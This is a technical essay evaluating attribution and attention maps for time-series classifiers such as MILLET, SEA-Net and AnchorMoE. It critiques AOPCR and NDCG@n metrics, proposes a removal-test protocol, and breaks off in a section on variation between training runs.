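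Suppose a second model always returns twice the logits of the first. It predicts the same classes and its map ranks the time points in the same order, but its AOPCR is 1.71 instead of 0.85. AOPCR is therefore fair for comparing two maps of one model, but it is fair for comparing maps of different models only if their logits have a similar scale.

### Removing measurements or removing embeddings

The worked example removes embeddings after the backbone has computed them. With conjunctive pooling, such a test always gives the contribution map the highest possible score, because the logit is the average of the remaining contributions and removing the largest ones lowers it the most. This holds even if the backbone has put evidence from one time point into the embedding of another.

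In the earlier example with the series 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, the backbone copies the previous measurement, so the map colours time point 4 although the spike is at time point 3. Removing embedding 4 lowers the logit from 1.2 to 0, which seems to confirm the map. Deleting measurement 4 instead leaves the series 0, 0, 6, 0, whose embeddings are 0, 0, 0, 6, and the logit rises to 1.5. Only this second test detects the error, because it reruns the backbone on the shortened series.

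Early and colleagues do not state explicitly whether they removed time points before or after the backbone. Their formula deletes measurements from the input series, which suggests removal before the backbone. They also say that the remaining time points keep their original position encodings, which is consistent with either option.

One of their results shows that they removed measurements before the backbone rather than embeddings, provided that they ranked and scored the time points for the same class. On the BeetleFly dataset, InceptionTime with conjunctive pooling had an AOPCR of −0.74 before they added position encodings. If they had removed embeddings, the map's ordering would have done at least as well as every random ordering on every series, so the score could not have been negative.

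Removing embeddings is still useful for checking the software. If a contribution map scores below another ordering in that test, the map contains a mistake, such as the double attention weight in MILLET's map for additive pooling. Serrano and Smith ran the same kind of removal experiment on text.

### Scores for MILLET's maps

Early and colleagues computed AOPCR on the 85 UCR datasets. The table gives the averages for single networks.

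| Map | FCN | ResNet | InceptionTime | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling (CAM) | 6.52 | 6.34 | 3.39 | 5.42 |
| Attention | −0.02 | 0.62 | −0.91 | −0.10 |
| Instance | 6.87 | 6.34 | 4.26 | 5.82 |
| Additive | 6.44 | 6.53 | 4.96 | 5.98 |
| Conjunctive | 6.36 | 6.44 | 4.55 | 5.78 |

Attention weights identify influential time points about as well as chance, while all the contribution maps do much better. Differences in logit scale are unlikely to explain this gap. Attention and additive pooling compute the same function of the embeddings, so comparing their rows is close to comparing two maps of one model. On ResNet, where the two heads are also equally accurate, the attention map scores 0.62 and the additive map scores 6.53.

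The differences among the contribution maps are too small to rank them. Average and instance pooling, another pair that computes the same function, differ by 0.87 on InceptionTime, which must be due to MILLET's other changes, such as its position encodings, padding and dropout, or to the training itself. Additive pooling leads conjunctive pooling by only 0.41 on the same backbone. When Early and colleagues combined five networks into one model, the average scores of the four contribution maps were within 0.16 of each other.

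Datasets with large logits also strongly influence the averages. InceptionTime with conjunctive pooling scored 15.89 on Adiac, which has 37 classes, and 0.64 on DistalPhalanxOutlineCorrect, which has two. If the logits on Adiac alone doubled, the model's average over all 85 datasets would rise by 0.19.

On WebTraffic, Early and colleagues tested only the combined models. These are the results for InceptionTime:

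| Map | AOPCR |
|---|---|
| Instance | 13.19 |
| Average pooling (CAM) | 12.47 |
| Conjunctive | 11.10 |
| Additive | 10.27 |
| Attention | −1.60 |
| SHAP, best result on any of MILLET's heads | −4.02 |

Attention again does worse than chance. The order of the contribution maps changes, with CAM now ahead of conjunctive and additive pooling. The best MILLET map also beats CAM on the other two backbones, scoring 14.52 against 12.78 on FCN and 24.88 against 21.00 on ResNet.

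Early and colleagues conclude from the UCR results that more complex backbones predict better but are less interpretable. FCN is the simplest of the three backbones and InceptionTime is the most complex. But this conclusion compares different models, so a difference in logit scale could produce the same pattern. The pattern is also missing on WebTraffic, where ResNet scores far above the simpler FCN.

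### SHAP's poor result

SHAP did badly on all three backbones. Its best scores were 1.98 on FCN, −0.04 on ResNet and −4.02 on InceptionTime.

Early and colleagues limited SHAP to 500 runs per explanation, each leaving out a random selection of time points. A WebTraffic series has 1,008 time points, so SHAP had to estimate 1,008 values from 500 results. The usual guided method of choosing which points to leave out would have started with 2,016 runs, which they judged to be too much computation. They also excluded versions of SHAP that group neighbouring time points, because they wanted a separate value for each one. Their result shows that SHAP with 500 random runs is a poor choice for long series, but it is only weak evidence about SHAP with more runs or with grouped time points.

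Too few runs cannot fully explain SHAP's low scores, because they would make the ranking noisy, and a purely noisy ranking should score about 0. On InceptionTime, SHAP scored between −4.02 and −5.95 with all four of MILLET's heads, which is consistently worse than chance. One possible cause is that SHAP estimates importance from series with many scattered gaps, and the model may respond to these quite differently than to an intact series.

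### How the training recipe changes the score

Rehman and Mondal trained MILLET's InceptionTime model with conjunctive pooling in two ways and tested it on WebTraffic. The table also gives NDCG@n, a score from 0 to 1 for how highly a map ranks the time points of the inserted pattern.

| Training | Accuracy | AOPCR | NDCG@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILLET's recipe, 1,500 epochs | 0.918 | 12.06 ± 1.21 | 0.643 ± 0.019 |
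| Shorter recipe, at most 400 epochs | 0.888 | 2.46 ± 0.66 | 0.681 ± 0.013 |

The longer recipe, which used more epochs (passes through the training data), raised AOPCR by a factor of 4.9 but lowered NDCG@n. Rehman and Mondal explain that a model becomes more confident as it trains, so its logits grow and each removal lowers them more, whether or not the ranking has improved. They advise against comparing AOPCR between papers.

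They attribute the difference to the length of training, but the recipes differ in other ways too. The shorter recipe holds back part of the training data and stops when results on that part no longer improve. In one run, training stopped after 184 epochs and kept the weights from epoch 124. The shorter recipe also uses label smoothing, which trains the model to give slightly uncertain answers.

Label smoothing limits the logits directly. Rehman and Mondal set it to 0.13. In its usual form, with ten classes, this gives the correct class a target probability of 0.883 and every other class 0.013. The training error is lowest when the logit of the correct class exceeds each of the others by

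ln(0.883 / 0.013) ≈ 4.2

MILLET's recipe uses a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so a wider gap between the correct class's score and the others always lowers the training error. Label smoothing could therefore account for much of the difference in AOPCR, even if both models were trained for the same length of time. Testing this would require a third model, trained for 1,500 epochs with label smoothing.

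Rehman and Mondal take the fall in NDCG@n as confirmation that the higher AOPCR does not reflect a better explanation. The fall does not confirm this, because NDCG@n measures localisation and AOPCR is meant to measure reliance. A model that trains for longer may come to rely only on the edges of a cut-off. A faithful map would then give the middle low scores, and its NDCG@n would fall. The argument about logit scale holds without this confirmation.

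They respond by basing all their claims about interpretation on NDCG@n, which is better for comparing models but does not test reliance. Another option is to make the removal test independent of scale, as Rehman and Mondal do by plotting changes relative to the original logit. In those plots, MILLET trained with its own recipe still beat their small SEA-Net model on three of the four series shown. Four series are too few to rank the models, but they suggest that MILLET's high scores are not due only to scale. However, dividing by the original logit gives a meaningless result when that logit is close to zero.

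The two groups also define AOPCR differently. Rehman and Mondal replace time points with the mean of the series and stop after 10% of the series, while Early and colleagues delete time points and stop after 50%. Rehman and Mondal's formula has no random baseline, although a caption in their appendix describes the score as the area between the model's curve and a random one. Anyone who reports AOPCR should therefore state these settings.

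### Comparing SEA-Net's pooling heads

Rehman and Mondal's own models all share one training recipe, so their scores are easier to compare, though the logit scale may still vary. Soft-max pooling had a lower AOPCR than class-wise pooling on all nine backbones tested with both. On the main SEA-Net backbone, soft-max pooling scored 1.68, class-wise 2.57 and top-k 2.50. MILLET's scores ranged from 1.59 to 3.32 across four training runs with the same recipe, so a difference of a few tenths between two models is weak evidence of a real difference.

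Soft-max pooling may score consistently low because of how the head combines evidence. Suppose a pattern spans 40 time points that share all the attention weight equally, each with a class score of 5, so the logit is 5. Replacing 20 of them with background that attracts no attention shifts their weight to the other 20, and the logit stays at 5. With class-wise pooling, the pattern's contribution to the logit would halve.

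Top-k pooling can hide reliance in a similar way. Suppose the head averages the 100 highest contributions in a series of 1,000 time points, and a pattern covers 200 time points that contribute 5 each. If a test removes 100 of them, the other 100 still give a logit of 5. A test that stops after removing 10% of the series would record no fall in the logit, even for a map that marks the whole pattern correctly.

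### Removal can create new evidence

A network trained on complete series gets a different kind of input when time points are removed, whatever the method. Deletion joins moments that were not next to each other. Deleting the quiet stretch between two heartbeats makes the second beat arrive early, and an ECG model may detect a premature beat. Deleting half the time points at random shortens a day in WebTraffic from 144 time points to about 72.

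Replacing time points keeps the length of the series but requires choosing a value. Replacing the near-zero period of a WebTraffic cut-off with zeros would hardly change the series, so the test would suggest that the model does not rely on the cut-off. Replacing it with the mean of the series would remove the low level but leave an abrupt step at each end. It would also create a perfectly smooth stretch that resembles the pattern of another class, Average, where the generator smooths part of the series.

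In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured the effect of the replacement using breast MRI volumes. Their transformer classified each volume as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They ranked the patches of each volume with several explanation methods, removed them in steps of 5%, and recorded the area under the curve of the model's confidence, which is lower when confidence falls faster.

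In the table, "far too dark" and "far too bright" mean values outside the range of all the test scans. Attention masking leaves a patch out of the transformer's attention computation, so no replacement value is needed.

| Ranking | Far too dark | Darkest value in the scan | Far too bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
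| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the far-too-dark value, all the rankings look about the same as random ones, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse. This is probably because the unnatural patches disrupt the network wherever they are. With attention masking, the same methods are clearly better than random. The best method also changes with the replacement, although the top two differ only slightly.

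Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking, but convolutional networks have no equivalent, because a filter needs some value at every time point. TimeMIL's attention layers could leave out a time point, but its convolutional backbone has already spread each measurement over neighbouring embeddings, so masking would test only the layers after the backbone.

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, found a similar dependence in image classifiers. Their explanation method scored significantly higher than an established one, MambaLRP, when they replaced pixels with the mean colour, but the advantage disappeared when they used a blurred version of the image instead.

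Some researchers retrain the model on data without the highlighted parts so that it learns to handle the gaps. The test then measures the new model rather than the original. If the new model predicts well, other parts of the data also contain enough information, but the original model may still have relied on the removed parts.

### Scattered and continuous gaps

The random baseline in AOPCR also has a weakness. It removes time points all over the series, which affects many more embeddings than removing the continuous stretches that a map usually highlights.

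Suppose someone replaces 50 of the 1,008 time points in a WebTraffic series. If they form one continuous stretch, they can affect at most 284 of InceptionTime's embeddings, or 28%. If they are scattered at random, almost every embedding has some of them in its receptive field, about 12 on average. With FCN, the continuous stretch affects 6% of the embeddings, and the scattered time points affect about half.

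Random removal may therefore lower the logit quickly just by damaging the whole series. A map that highlights one compact stretch can then get a negative AOPCR even if the model relies on that stretch to some degree. This may partly explain why attention maps had their lowest scores on InceptionTime, the backbone with the longest receptive field.

A tester can make a fairer baseline by shifting the whole map along the series, which removes stretches of the same shape from other places. In WebTraffic, shifting by whole days also keeps the removed points at the same times of day.

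### Evidence that occurs more than once

Suppose an ECG contains two premature beats, and the model needs only one to predict "contains a premature beat". Removing either beat alone leaves the score unchanged, but removing both lowers it sharply. A test that removes one stretch at a time would suggest that neither beat matters.

When either of two beats is enough for the prediction, removing only one may not lower the classifier's score. AOPCR partly solves this problem by removing time points cumulatively, so the score falls once both beats are gone. But a map that ranks one beat first and the other in the lower half gets little credit, even though it has correctly found a beat that is enough for the prediction.

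The opposite test starts with every time point removed and restores them in the map's order. In the example, the score recovers as soon as the first beat returns. This tests whether a stretch is sufficient for the prediction, rather than necessary, as removal does. The two tests can rank maps differently. With attention masking, Poolpol and colleagues found that Gradient Attention Rollout did best in the first 30% of removals, while Grad-CAM did best at restoring the prediction.

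Evidence can also depend on a combination of measurements. Suppose a score is the product of two quantities, a = 2 and b = 3, and the reference for both is 0. Kakati and Puhan's rule for products divides the score of 6 equally, giving each quantity 3. These parts add up exactly to the score, but setting either quantity to 0 lowers the score by 6. They therefore warn that an exact breakdown of a logit does not predict the effect of an intervention. The warning applies to any backbone that combines measurements, including those in MILLET and SEA-Net.

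### Maps for one class and maps for all classes

AOPCR measures changes in the logit of one class, which puts attention weights at a disadvantage because they are not specific to any class. Poolpol and colleagues separated this disadvantage from the quality of the maps by averaging each gradient method's maps over all classes, ignoring signs, and comparing the results with attention maps.

Before the averaging, Grad-CAM scored 0.336, clearly better than the 0.407 scored by the last layer's attention weights. After the averaging, it scored 0.475, which was worse than the attention weights. Part of its earlier advantage had come from being given the class to explain.

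The same can happen in the four-point example, where the second class had contributions of 1.8, −0.5, 0 and 0. Averaging the absolute contributions over both classes gives 1.35, 1.25, 0.1 and 0. These values rank the time points in the same order as the attention weights, so they also score 0.05 for the first class. The attention map scores poorly in this example only because it leaves out the class and sign of each contribution.

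MILLET's attention maps may therefore show what matters to the model overall better than their AOPCR suggests. Testing this would require a score that counts both increases and decreases in every logit. The low AOPCR is still a good reason to use a contribution map for the usual question of why the model predicted a certain class.

### A protocol for a removal test

The following procedure tests the map of one trained model. It uses AOPCR's basic idea with safeguards against the problems above.

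1. **Choose the score.** Take the logit of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up, and keep the same two classes throughout. Also record when the predicted class changes, since this does not depend on the scale of the logits.

2. **Edit the input.** Use recordings from the test set and change the measurements before they enter the backbone. If the software standardises each series, make the changes afterwards, so that a gap does not rescale the rest of the recording.

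3. **Use at least two replacements.** One can be a straight line across the gap. The other should look natural, such as the same hours from another day or a normal heartbeat from the same patient. In Pahde and colleagues' ECGs with an inserted artefact, the ideal replacement would be the original first second of the recording.

4. **Check that the replacements are neutral.** Insert them into stretches without any class pattern, where these are known. If the score changes a lot, the replacement itself acts as evidence, and another one is necessary.

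5. **Remove time points in the map's order.** Steps of 1% for the first tenth of the series and 5% after that, up to half, catch short patterns without too many runs. In a second round, widen each gap by half the receptive field on both sides. If the score falls only in this round, the decisive measurements probably lie next to the coloured stretch.

6. **Compare with shifted maps.** Repeat the removals with about 20 copies of the map, each shifted by a different amount. If the same abnormality occurs at every heartbeat, some shifted copies will cover it too, so a small difference may be a sign of repeated evidence.

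7. **Run the opposite tests.** Restore time points in the map's order, starting from a series in which everything has been replaced. Then take the original series and remove the stretches that the map shows as evidence against the class, which should raise the score.

8. **Report a result that does not depend on scale.** For each recording, count how many shifted copies cause a smaller average fall than the real map does. Doubling all the logits leaves this count unchanged. Give the results for each replacement separately, because an average could hide a disagreement between them.

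The main comparison uses one map, 20 shifted copies, two replacements and 18 removal steps, which requires 757 runs per recording. Early and colleagues measured 8 milliseconds per prediction with conjunctive pooling, so the runs would take about six seconds. A hospital could test several hundred recordings in an hour before deciding whether to show the maps to its cardiologists.

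## Testing location against planted patterns

Removal tests measure only how much a classifier relies on the highlighted regions. To test localisation, researchers plant a pattern at a recorded position in each artificial time series, train a classifier on the class labels alone, and compare the regions it highlights with the recorded positions.

### Ten classes of artificial web traffic

Early and colleagues built WebTraffic for this purpose. Each series has 1,008 time points and imitates a week of visits to a streaming or shopping site. The generator starts with a daily wave, makes it higher at weekends, adds noise and sets any negative values to zero. The height, shape and timing of the waves vary between series. At this stage every series belongs to the class None. The generator then changes part of a series to produce one of nine other classes.

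| Class | Change to the series |
|---|---|
| Spikes | Raises or lowers single time points, each with a probability of 1% |
| Flip | Reverses a window in time |
| Skew | Moves the middle of a window earlier or later, stretching one side and compressing the other |
| Noise | Adds random noise to a window |
| Cutoff | Sets a window to almost zero |
| Average | Smooths a window with a moving average |
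| Wander | Adds or subtracts a steadily growing trend |
| Peak | Raises a window in a smooth bump |
| Trough | Lowers a window in a smooth dip |

Except in the Spikes class, the window has a random start and a random length of 36 to 288 time points (six hours to two days). The training and test sets each contain 500 series, 50 per class. The classifier never receives the locations.

The released generator is a better basis for rebuilding the data than the printed settings. The paper gives the background noise a standard deviation of 2 to 4. At that level, the extra noise in the Noise class would raise the total noise by 12% at most, and usually by far less. A network could hardly detect such a small change as often as Early and colleagues report, so the printed range is probably a misprint.

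The recorded windows are also too long for some patterns. For Peak and Trough, the generator uses a bell curve that extends five standard deviations to each side of its centre. The curve falls below 5% of its full height after about 2.4 standard deviations, so roughly half of each window hardly differs from ordinary traffic. But the record includes every time point in the window as part of the pattern.

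### From a ranking to a score

NDCG@n stands for "normalised discounted cumulative gain" and comes from research on search engines, where relevant results should appear near the top of the list. Here n is the number of time points that carry the planted pattern. The tester ranks all time points by their value in the map and looks at the first n. If r_p is 1 when the time point at rank p belongs to the pattern and 0 otherwise, then

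DCG@n = Σ r_p / log₂(p + 1), for p = 1 to n

NDCG@n = DCG@n / IDCG@n

where IDCG@n is the same sum with every r_p equal to 1. A perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose a pattern has three time points, and the map places true ones at ranks 1 and 3 but not at rank 2. The score is

(1 + 0 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.63 + 0.5) = 0.70

NDCG@n would be 0.77 with the two hits at ranks 1 and 2, and 0.53 with them at ranks 2 and 3. Early and colleagues chose it because it gives a higher score to a map that places true time points near the top of its ranking. They also considered separate measures of how many highlighted points are true and how many true points are highlighted, but those do not depend on the order.

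Order matters less for long windows. If the pattern covers 160 time points, a hit has a weight of 1 at rank 1, 0.19 at rank 40 and 0.14 at rank 160. Apart from the first few ranks, the score is close to a simple count of hits.

A random ranking scores n/t on average, where n is the number of true time points and t is the length of the series. This is 0.16 for an average window of 162 time points, but only 0.01 for the Spikes class, which has about ten true time points per series. The average over the nine classes with a pattern is about 0.14, which is the baseline for WebTraffic scores, rather than 0 or 0.5.

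The same error also affects the score very differently in different classes. If a map highlights everything ten time points too late, it still covers about 94% of an average window but misses nearly all the spikes. Averaging the score over classes hides this difference. The score also depends only on how the contributions rank, so a map in which every contribution counts against the class can score 1, as long as the contributions in the planted window are the least negative.

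### MILLET's scores

The table gives the results for InceptionTime, with five networks combined into each model.

| Map | NDCG@n |
|---|---|
| Average pooling (CAM) | 0.707 |
| Instance | 0.704 |
| Conjunctive | 0.694 |
| Additive | 0.684 |
| Attention | 0.420 |
| SHAP, best result on any of MILLET's heads | 0.259 |

All four contribution maps locate the planted patterns far better than chance, but their scores are too close to rank them. When Rehman and Mondal trained the conjunctive model four times, its score varied by 0.013, although they used single networks, which vary more than combined networks.

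Early and colleagues attribute CAM's small lead to the sparseness of MILLET's maps, which may leave out part of a window, such as the middle of a cut-off. This may well lower the scores of some maps, but the difference of 0.003 between CAM and instance pooling is too small to need explaining.

Attention weights scored three times the chance level, but their AOPCR was worse than that of random orderings on the same model. So attention can find the planted window fairly often but still rank time points poorly by their effect on the class score. SHAP shows the same mismatch to a lesser degree. A team that ran only one of the two tests would misjudge either map.

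The backbone affects the score more than the choice among contribution maps does. The best MILLET score was 0.540 with FCN and 0.591 with ResNet. One reason may be that each FCN embedding depends on only 14 time points, too few to recognise a pattern such as a reversed day. But a long receptive field can also raise the score by spreading the highlighting across a window, even if the prediction doesn't depend on every measurement in it.

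Early and colleagues could not compute NDCG@n for the UCR datasets because those datasets have no marked patterns. All their measured evidence about location therefore comes from WebTraffic.

### SEA-Net's higher score

Rehman and Mondal report the following results on WebTraffic, with the spread between training runs where they give one.

| Model | Runs | Accuracy | NDCG@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Net, main model | 3 | 0.931 ± 0.032 | 0.765 ± 0.013 |
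| SEA-Net, gated (mean) encoder | 3 | 0.955 ± 0.002 | 0.750 ± 0.018 |
| MILLET, retrained under the same budget | 4 | 0.888 ± 0.007 | 0.681 ± 0.013 |
| MILLET, published average for single networks | 5 | 0.924 | 0.674 |
| MILLET, published combined model | 1 | 0.940 | 0.694 |

SEA-Net's main model scores 0.084 higher than the retrained MILLET, a gap more than six times the spread of either model. The models were trained only three and four times, but chance variation in training is unlikely to produce a gap this large. SEA-Net also beats both published MILLET figures, so the shorter training does not explain its lead.

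Part of the gap may come from MILLET's lower accuracy. Rehman and Mondal score the map for the class that the model predicts. When the prediction is wrong, they score the wrong class's map, and there is little reason to expect it to highlight the planted window. If all wrong predictions scored zero, the correct ones would average about 0.77 for MILLET and 0.82 for SEA-Net, so most of SEA-Net's lead would remain even in this extreme case.

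Rehman and Mondal varied κ, the fraction of time points whose contributions count towards the logit, to find out whether top-k pooling contributes to the lead. NDCG@n was 0.722 with all time points (κ = 1), 0.732 at κ = 0.5, 0.733 at κ = 0.25 and 0.755 at κ = 0.1, then fell at κ = 0.05. Each figure comes from one training run.

Scores vary between runs, so the gain of 0.033 is only a rough estimate. The class-wise head, which equals top-k pooling at κ = 1, scored 0.722 at first and 0.733 in a separate run. The main model with κ = 0.1 scored 0.786 in a later run.

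Better evidence comes from their other encoders. They trained both class-wise and top-k pooling with each of eight small encoders, and top-k pooling had the higher NDCG@n on all eight, by an average of 0.046. If the two heads were equally good, top-k pooling would win on all eight by chance about once in 256 times. But top-k pooling is not clearly the best head. Another of their heads, which learns for each class how far to move from the average contribution towards the largest one, beat it on four of the eight encoders and lost on the other four.

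The best κ probably depends on pattern length. At κ = 0.1, the head averages 101 time points, which is well within WebTraffic's range of 36 to 288. A team looking for one premature beat in a long ECG might need a much smaller value.

Rehman and Mondal acknowledge that they also designed SEA-Net on WebTraffic. They compared about 70 combinations of encoder and pooling head on it. A model chosen from many by its results on one dataset tends to look better there than it would elsewhere, partly because some of its advantage there is luck. A new test set from the public generator would remove the luck, but it would contain the same nine kinds of pattern, so testing whether the design generalises would require different patterns.

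### A model that needs only the edges

A map can get a high NDCG@n even if the model does not rely on the highlighted time points, and a faithful map can get a low one. For example, if a Cutoff series has a planted window of 160 time points and the model depends only on the first 20 and the last 20 of them, changing the 120 measurements in between has no effect on the model's output.

A faithful map for this model highlights 40 time points. If it ranks these first and the others in random order, it scores about 0.45. A map that highlights the entire window scores 1, although three quarters of the measurements it highlights have no influence.

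Both results can come from contribution maps that split the logit exactly. Because InceptionTime has a long receptive field, training may produce a network in which only the embeddings near the edges contribute, or one in which all 160 do. The two networks could respond to the same 40 measurements and give the same predictions, but the first would have an NDCG@n score of 0.45 and the second a score of 1.

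The published Cutoff maps, which mainly highlight the two ends of the window, may therefore score lower because they show the model's behaviour correctly. The Peak class has a similar problem. A map that perfectly highlights the half of a 162-point window where the bump is visible, and ranks the rest at random, scores about 0.64. To score higher, it would have to pick out time points where the planted bump has hardly changed the traffic.

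NDCG@n is still the right measure for someone who wants the map to mark the whole event. For example, a technician removing the affected hours from a recording needs the map to highlight the middle of the cut-off as well as its edges.

### TimeMIL's example maps

Chen and colleagues introduce TimeMIL as a framework for "better localization of patterns of interest". The only evidence for this in the main text is example attention maps, including some for a synthetic dataset. They report no localisation or removal score there.

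The examples show that TimeMIL can highlight the relevant pattern, but not how often it does so. Even if it highlighted the pattern in only half of the test series, there would be many good examples to choose from. Measuring the frequency would take little extra work, since whoever generates a synthetic dataset can record where they put each pattern. They could then rank the time points in each test series by the class token's attention weights and compute NDCG@n.

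MILLET's score of 0.420 for attention weights is not a reliable guide to what TimeMIL would achieve, because TimeMIL computes its weights differently.

### Distractors and unmarked clues

WebTraffic has no conspicuous event that the classifier should ignore, apart from the regular daily peaks. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorMoE*, added such events to their test data. Their classifier cuts a series with several variables into short segments, called patches, and sends each patch to a few of several small networks, called experts. The logit of a class is the sum of the patches' contributions:

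logit(c) = Σ A_p(c)

where A_p(c) is the signed contribution of patch p. AnchorMoE is not one of the attention-based bag models, but its map has the same form as MILLET's contribution maps. It also has the same limit, because each patch's embedding includes a comparison with the average of all patches.

They built four synthetic datasets with three classes. Each series has 128 time points and four variables filled with random noise. The class pattern consists of one or two short shapes, such as a sine wave or a bump, each 16 time points long. The datasets differ in what else they contain:

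- Localized-Context has one class shape and a weak shift of the whole fourth variable, whose size depends on the class.
- Composition-Context has the same kind of shift and two class shapes, one in each half of the series.
- Distractor has two class shapes and one strong shape unrelated to the class.
- Multi-Distractor has two class shapes and three unrelated ones.

Only the class shapes count as correct locations. Xie and colleagues trained on 900 series and, in each of three runs, tested the maps on up to 120 correctly classified series. Testing only correctly classified series separates location from classification accuracy, which SEA-Net's scores mix, but it leaves the maps for wrong predictions untested.

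They measured location with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted patches that are correct, and recall is the share of correct patches that the map highlights. AUPRC summarises how precision changes with recall as the tester counts more of the ranked patches as highlighted. Unlike NDCG@n, it takes the whole ranking into account.

| Dataset | Random ranking | Best other method | AnchorMoE |
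|---|---|---|---|
| Localized-Context | 0.199 | 0.353 (FIT) | 0.584 |
| Composition-Context | 0.389 | 0.510 (FIT) | 0.643 |
| Distractor | 0.392 | 0.734 (Integrated Gradients) | 0.799 |
| Multi-Distractor | 0.396 | 0.657 (Integrated Gradients) | 0.746 |

FIT changes parts of the input and measures the effect on the output, while Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a neutral input to the real one. AnchorMoE was best on all four datasets. Xie and colleagues compared it only with methods that explain already trained models, not with MILLET or TimeMIL. They do not state explicitly which trained classifier these methods explained. If it was a model other than AnchorMoE, the results depend on the behaviour of the models as well as the quality of the maps.

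The distractor datasets are easier to interpret than the context datasets because the unrelated shape carries no information about the class. A map that highlights it therefore reveals a fault in either the model or the explanation. In the context datasets, a model may use the weak shift to make correct predictions, since the shift is related to the class. A faithful map would then highlight time points that are wrong according to the record. On Localized-Context the simplest gradient method scored 0.148, below random. The low score may mean that the method explained the model badly, or that it correctly showed the model using the shift.

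In that test, Xie and colleagues looked at as many of AnchorMoE's top-ranked patches as there were correct ones, and only 56% of them were correct. Some of the others may be errors of the map, and some may show that the model used the shift. One could separate the two by removing the shift from the test series and checking whether the class scores fall.

Accuracy was a poor indicator of how well a model located the planted patterns in these experiments. AnchorMoE has a component that reduces the weight of patches it rates as unreliable. Removing this component had only a moderate effect on accuracy across 18 real datasets, but it made location scores on the synthetic data much worse.

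### Retraining on the top fifth

For real datasets, where nobody had marked the class patterns, Xie and colleagues kept the 20% of time points that each method ranked highest and masked the rest. They then retrained a separate classifier on what remained and measured its accuracy.

| Dataset | Random 20% | FIT | AnchorMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterTrajectories | 0.771 | 0.939 | 0.938 |
| SpokenArabicDigits | 0.748 | 0.961 | 0.962 |
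| Heartbeat | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.729 |
| NATOPS | 0.624 | 0.844 | 0.837 |
| DuckDuckGeese | 0.353 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| PEMS-SF | 0.437 | 0.790 | 0.836 |
| Cricket | 0.713 | 0.880 | 0.940 |

AnchorMoE and FIT both beat a random choice on every dataset, and neither was consistently better than the other. The random choice also did well on several datasets. Neighbouring measurements are often similar, so a random fifth of them can preserve the general shape of a series.

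As in any retraining test, the result describes the new classifier rather than the original model. The choice of time points can also reveal the class by itself. Suppose a map always highlights the start of the series when the model predicts class A and the end when it predicts class B. A new classifier could distinguish the classes from which part is masked, even if the remaining measurements were noise.

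Xie and colleagues also conclude that this accuracy alone cannot establish faithfulness, and add a removal test. They remove time points from most to least important, then in the opposite order, and compare the losses in accuracy. The difference between the two losses was largest for AnchorMoE on all seven datasets, including those where FIT had won or tied the retraining test. On Heartbeat, it was 0.431 for AnchorMoE and 0.347 for FIT.

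### Building a test for one's own data

To test whether a type of model can locate premature beats, a hospital should start with real ECGs that contain none, because artificial backgrounds lack the drift, noise and variation between patients found in real recordings. The hospital should assign each patient to the training or test set before planting any beats, so that no patient appears in both.

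The planted pattern should resemble the medical sign. For a premature beat, the team can move one heartbeat earlier and lengthen the pause after it, varying how early the beat comes. The pattern's position should be random, because a model with position encodings could otherwise learn the position instead of the pattern.

Cutting and joining a recording leaves small jumps, which the model may learn as a shortcut. The team should edit the negative recordings with the same software, for instance by replacing a normal beat with another normal beat from the same patient. The jumps then occur in both classes and no longer help the model tell the classes apart.

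Keeping the original of every edited recording lets the team mark only the time points whose values have clearly changed, which avoids the oversized windows of WebTraffic's Peak class. The team can also mark where a P wave is missing if someone deleted it from a known place.

The original measurements, from before the pattern was planted, can also serve as replacements in a removal test. Researchers can restore them one segment at a time and measure how much the classifier relies on each segment. They can then compare the attention map with both this reliance and the planted location.

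Two further versions of the dataset make the test harder. In one, the team adds a conspicuous disturbance to equal shares of positive and negative recordings, and a good map should not highlight it. In the other, the disturbance occurs only in positive recordings, like the artefact in the hypertrophy experiment, and the team records its location separately. If the map highlights this disturbance and replacing it with the original measurements lowers the class score, the map has correctly shown that the model is flawed because it relies on the disturbance.

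The team should report NDCG@n separately for each kind of pattern, next to the chance level n/t, and give results both for the correctly classified recordings alone and for all recordings. Repeating the calculation with the marked stretches widened by half a receptive field on each side also helps. A map that scores well only with the wider marks finds the right neighbourhood but not the exact time points. Widening the marks also raises the chance level, so the team has to recalculate it.

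The test can detect smaller differences when it uses more recordings. If the scores of single recordings have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of their average is 0.035 for 50 recordings and 0.0125 for 400. WebTraffic's 50 test series per class are therefore too few to detect small differences between maps within one class. The team should also generate a final test set with new random settings and leave it unused until they have chosen the model.

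To test the model the hospital already uses, rather than one trained on planted data, the team can insert a real premature beat into normal recordings from the same patient and check whether the prediction changes. When it changes, the model has responded to the insertion, and the team can check whether the map highlights the inserted beat. Otherwise, the model has missed the beat, and there is no reason to expect a map for the predicted class to highlight it.

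## Repeating the training run and varying the design

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same recordings produce different networks. These networks often have the same accuracy but highlight different regions, so even thorough testing of one trained network does not show what a second run would have highlighted.

### Same error, different evidence

If a long pause follows every premature beat in a training set, a network can recognise the class by the early beat, the pause or both. The logit is the same whether the beat and the pause contribute 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5. The training error depends only on the logits, so it doesn't favour any of these solutions. Which solution the network reaches depends on its starting weights, the order of the training examples and the values that dropout switches off.

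Each of the three maps can be faithful to its own network. But a reader who has only the first map can't tell whether the pause is irrelevant to the class or the first network just doesn't use it. One map is therefore weak evidence about where the class pattern lies, even when it passes a removal test.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured how much networks of similar accuracy differ. They trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets, varying the starting weights, the order of the examples, the dropout or all three. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, every pool's average accuracy was between 85.7% and 86.8%, but for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the near-best networks predicted different classes.

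They also compared the importance maps of pairs of networks that predicted the same class, using the overlap

S = (number of inputs in the top k of both maps) / k

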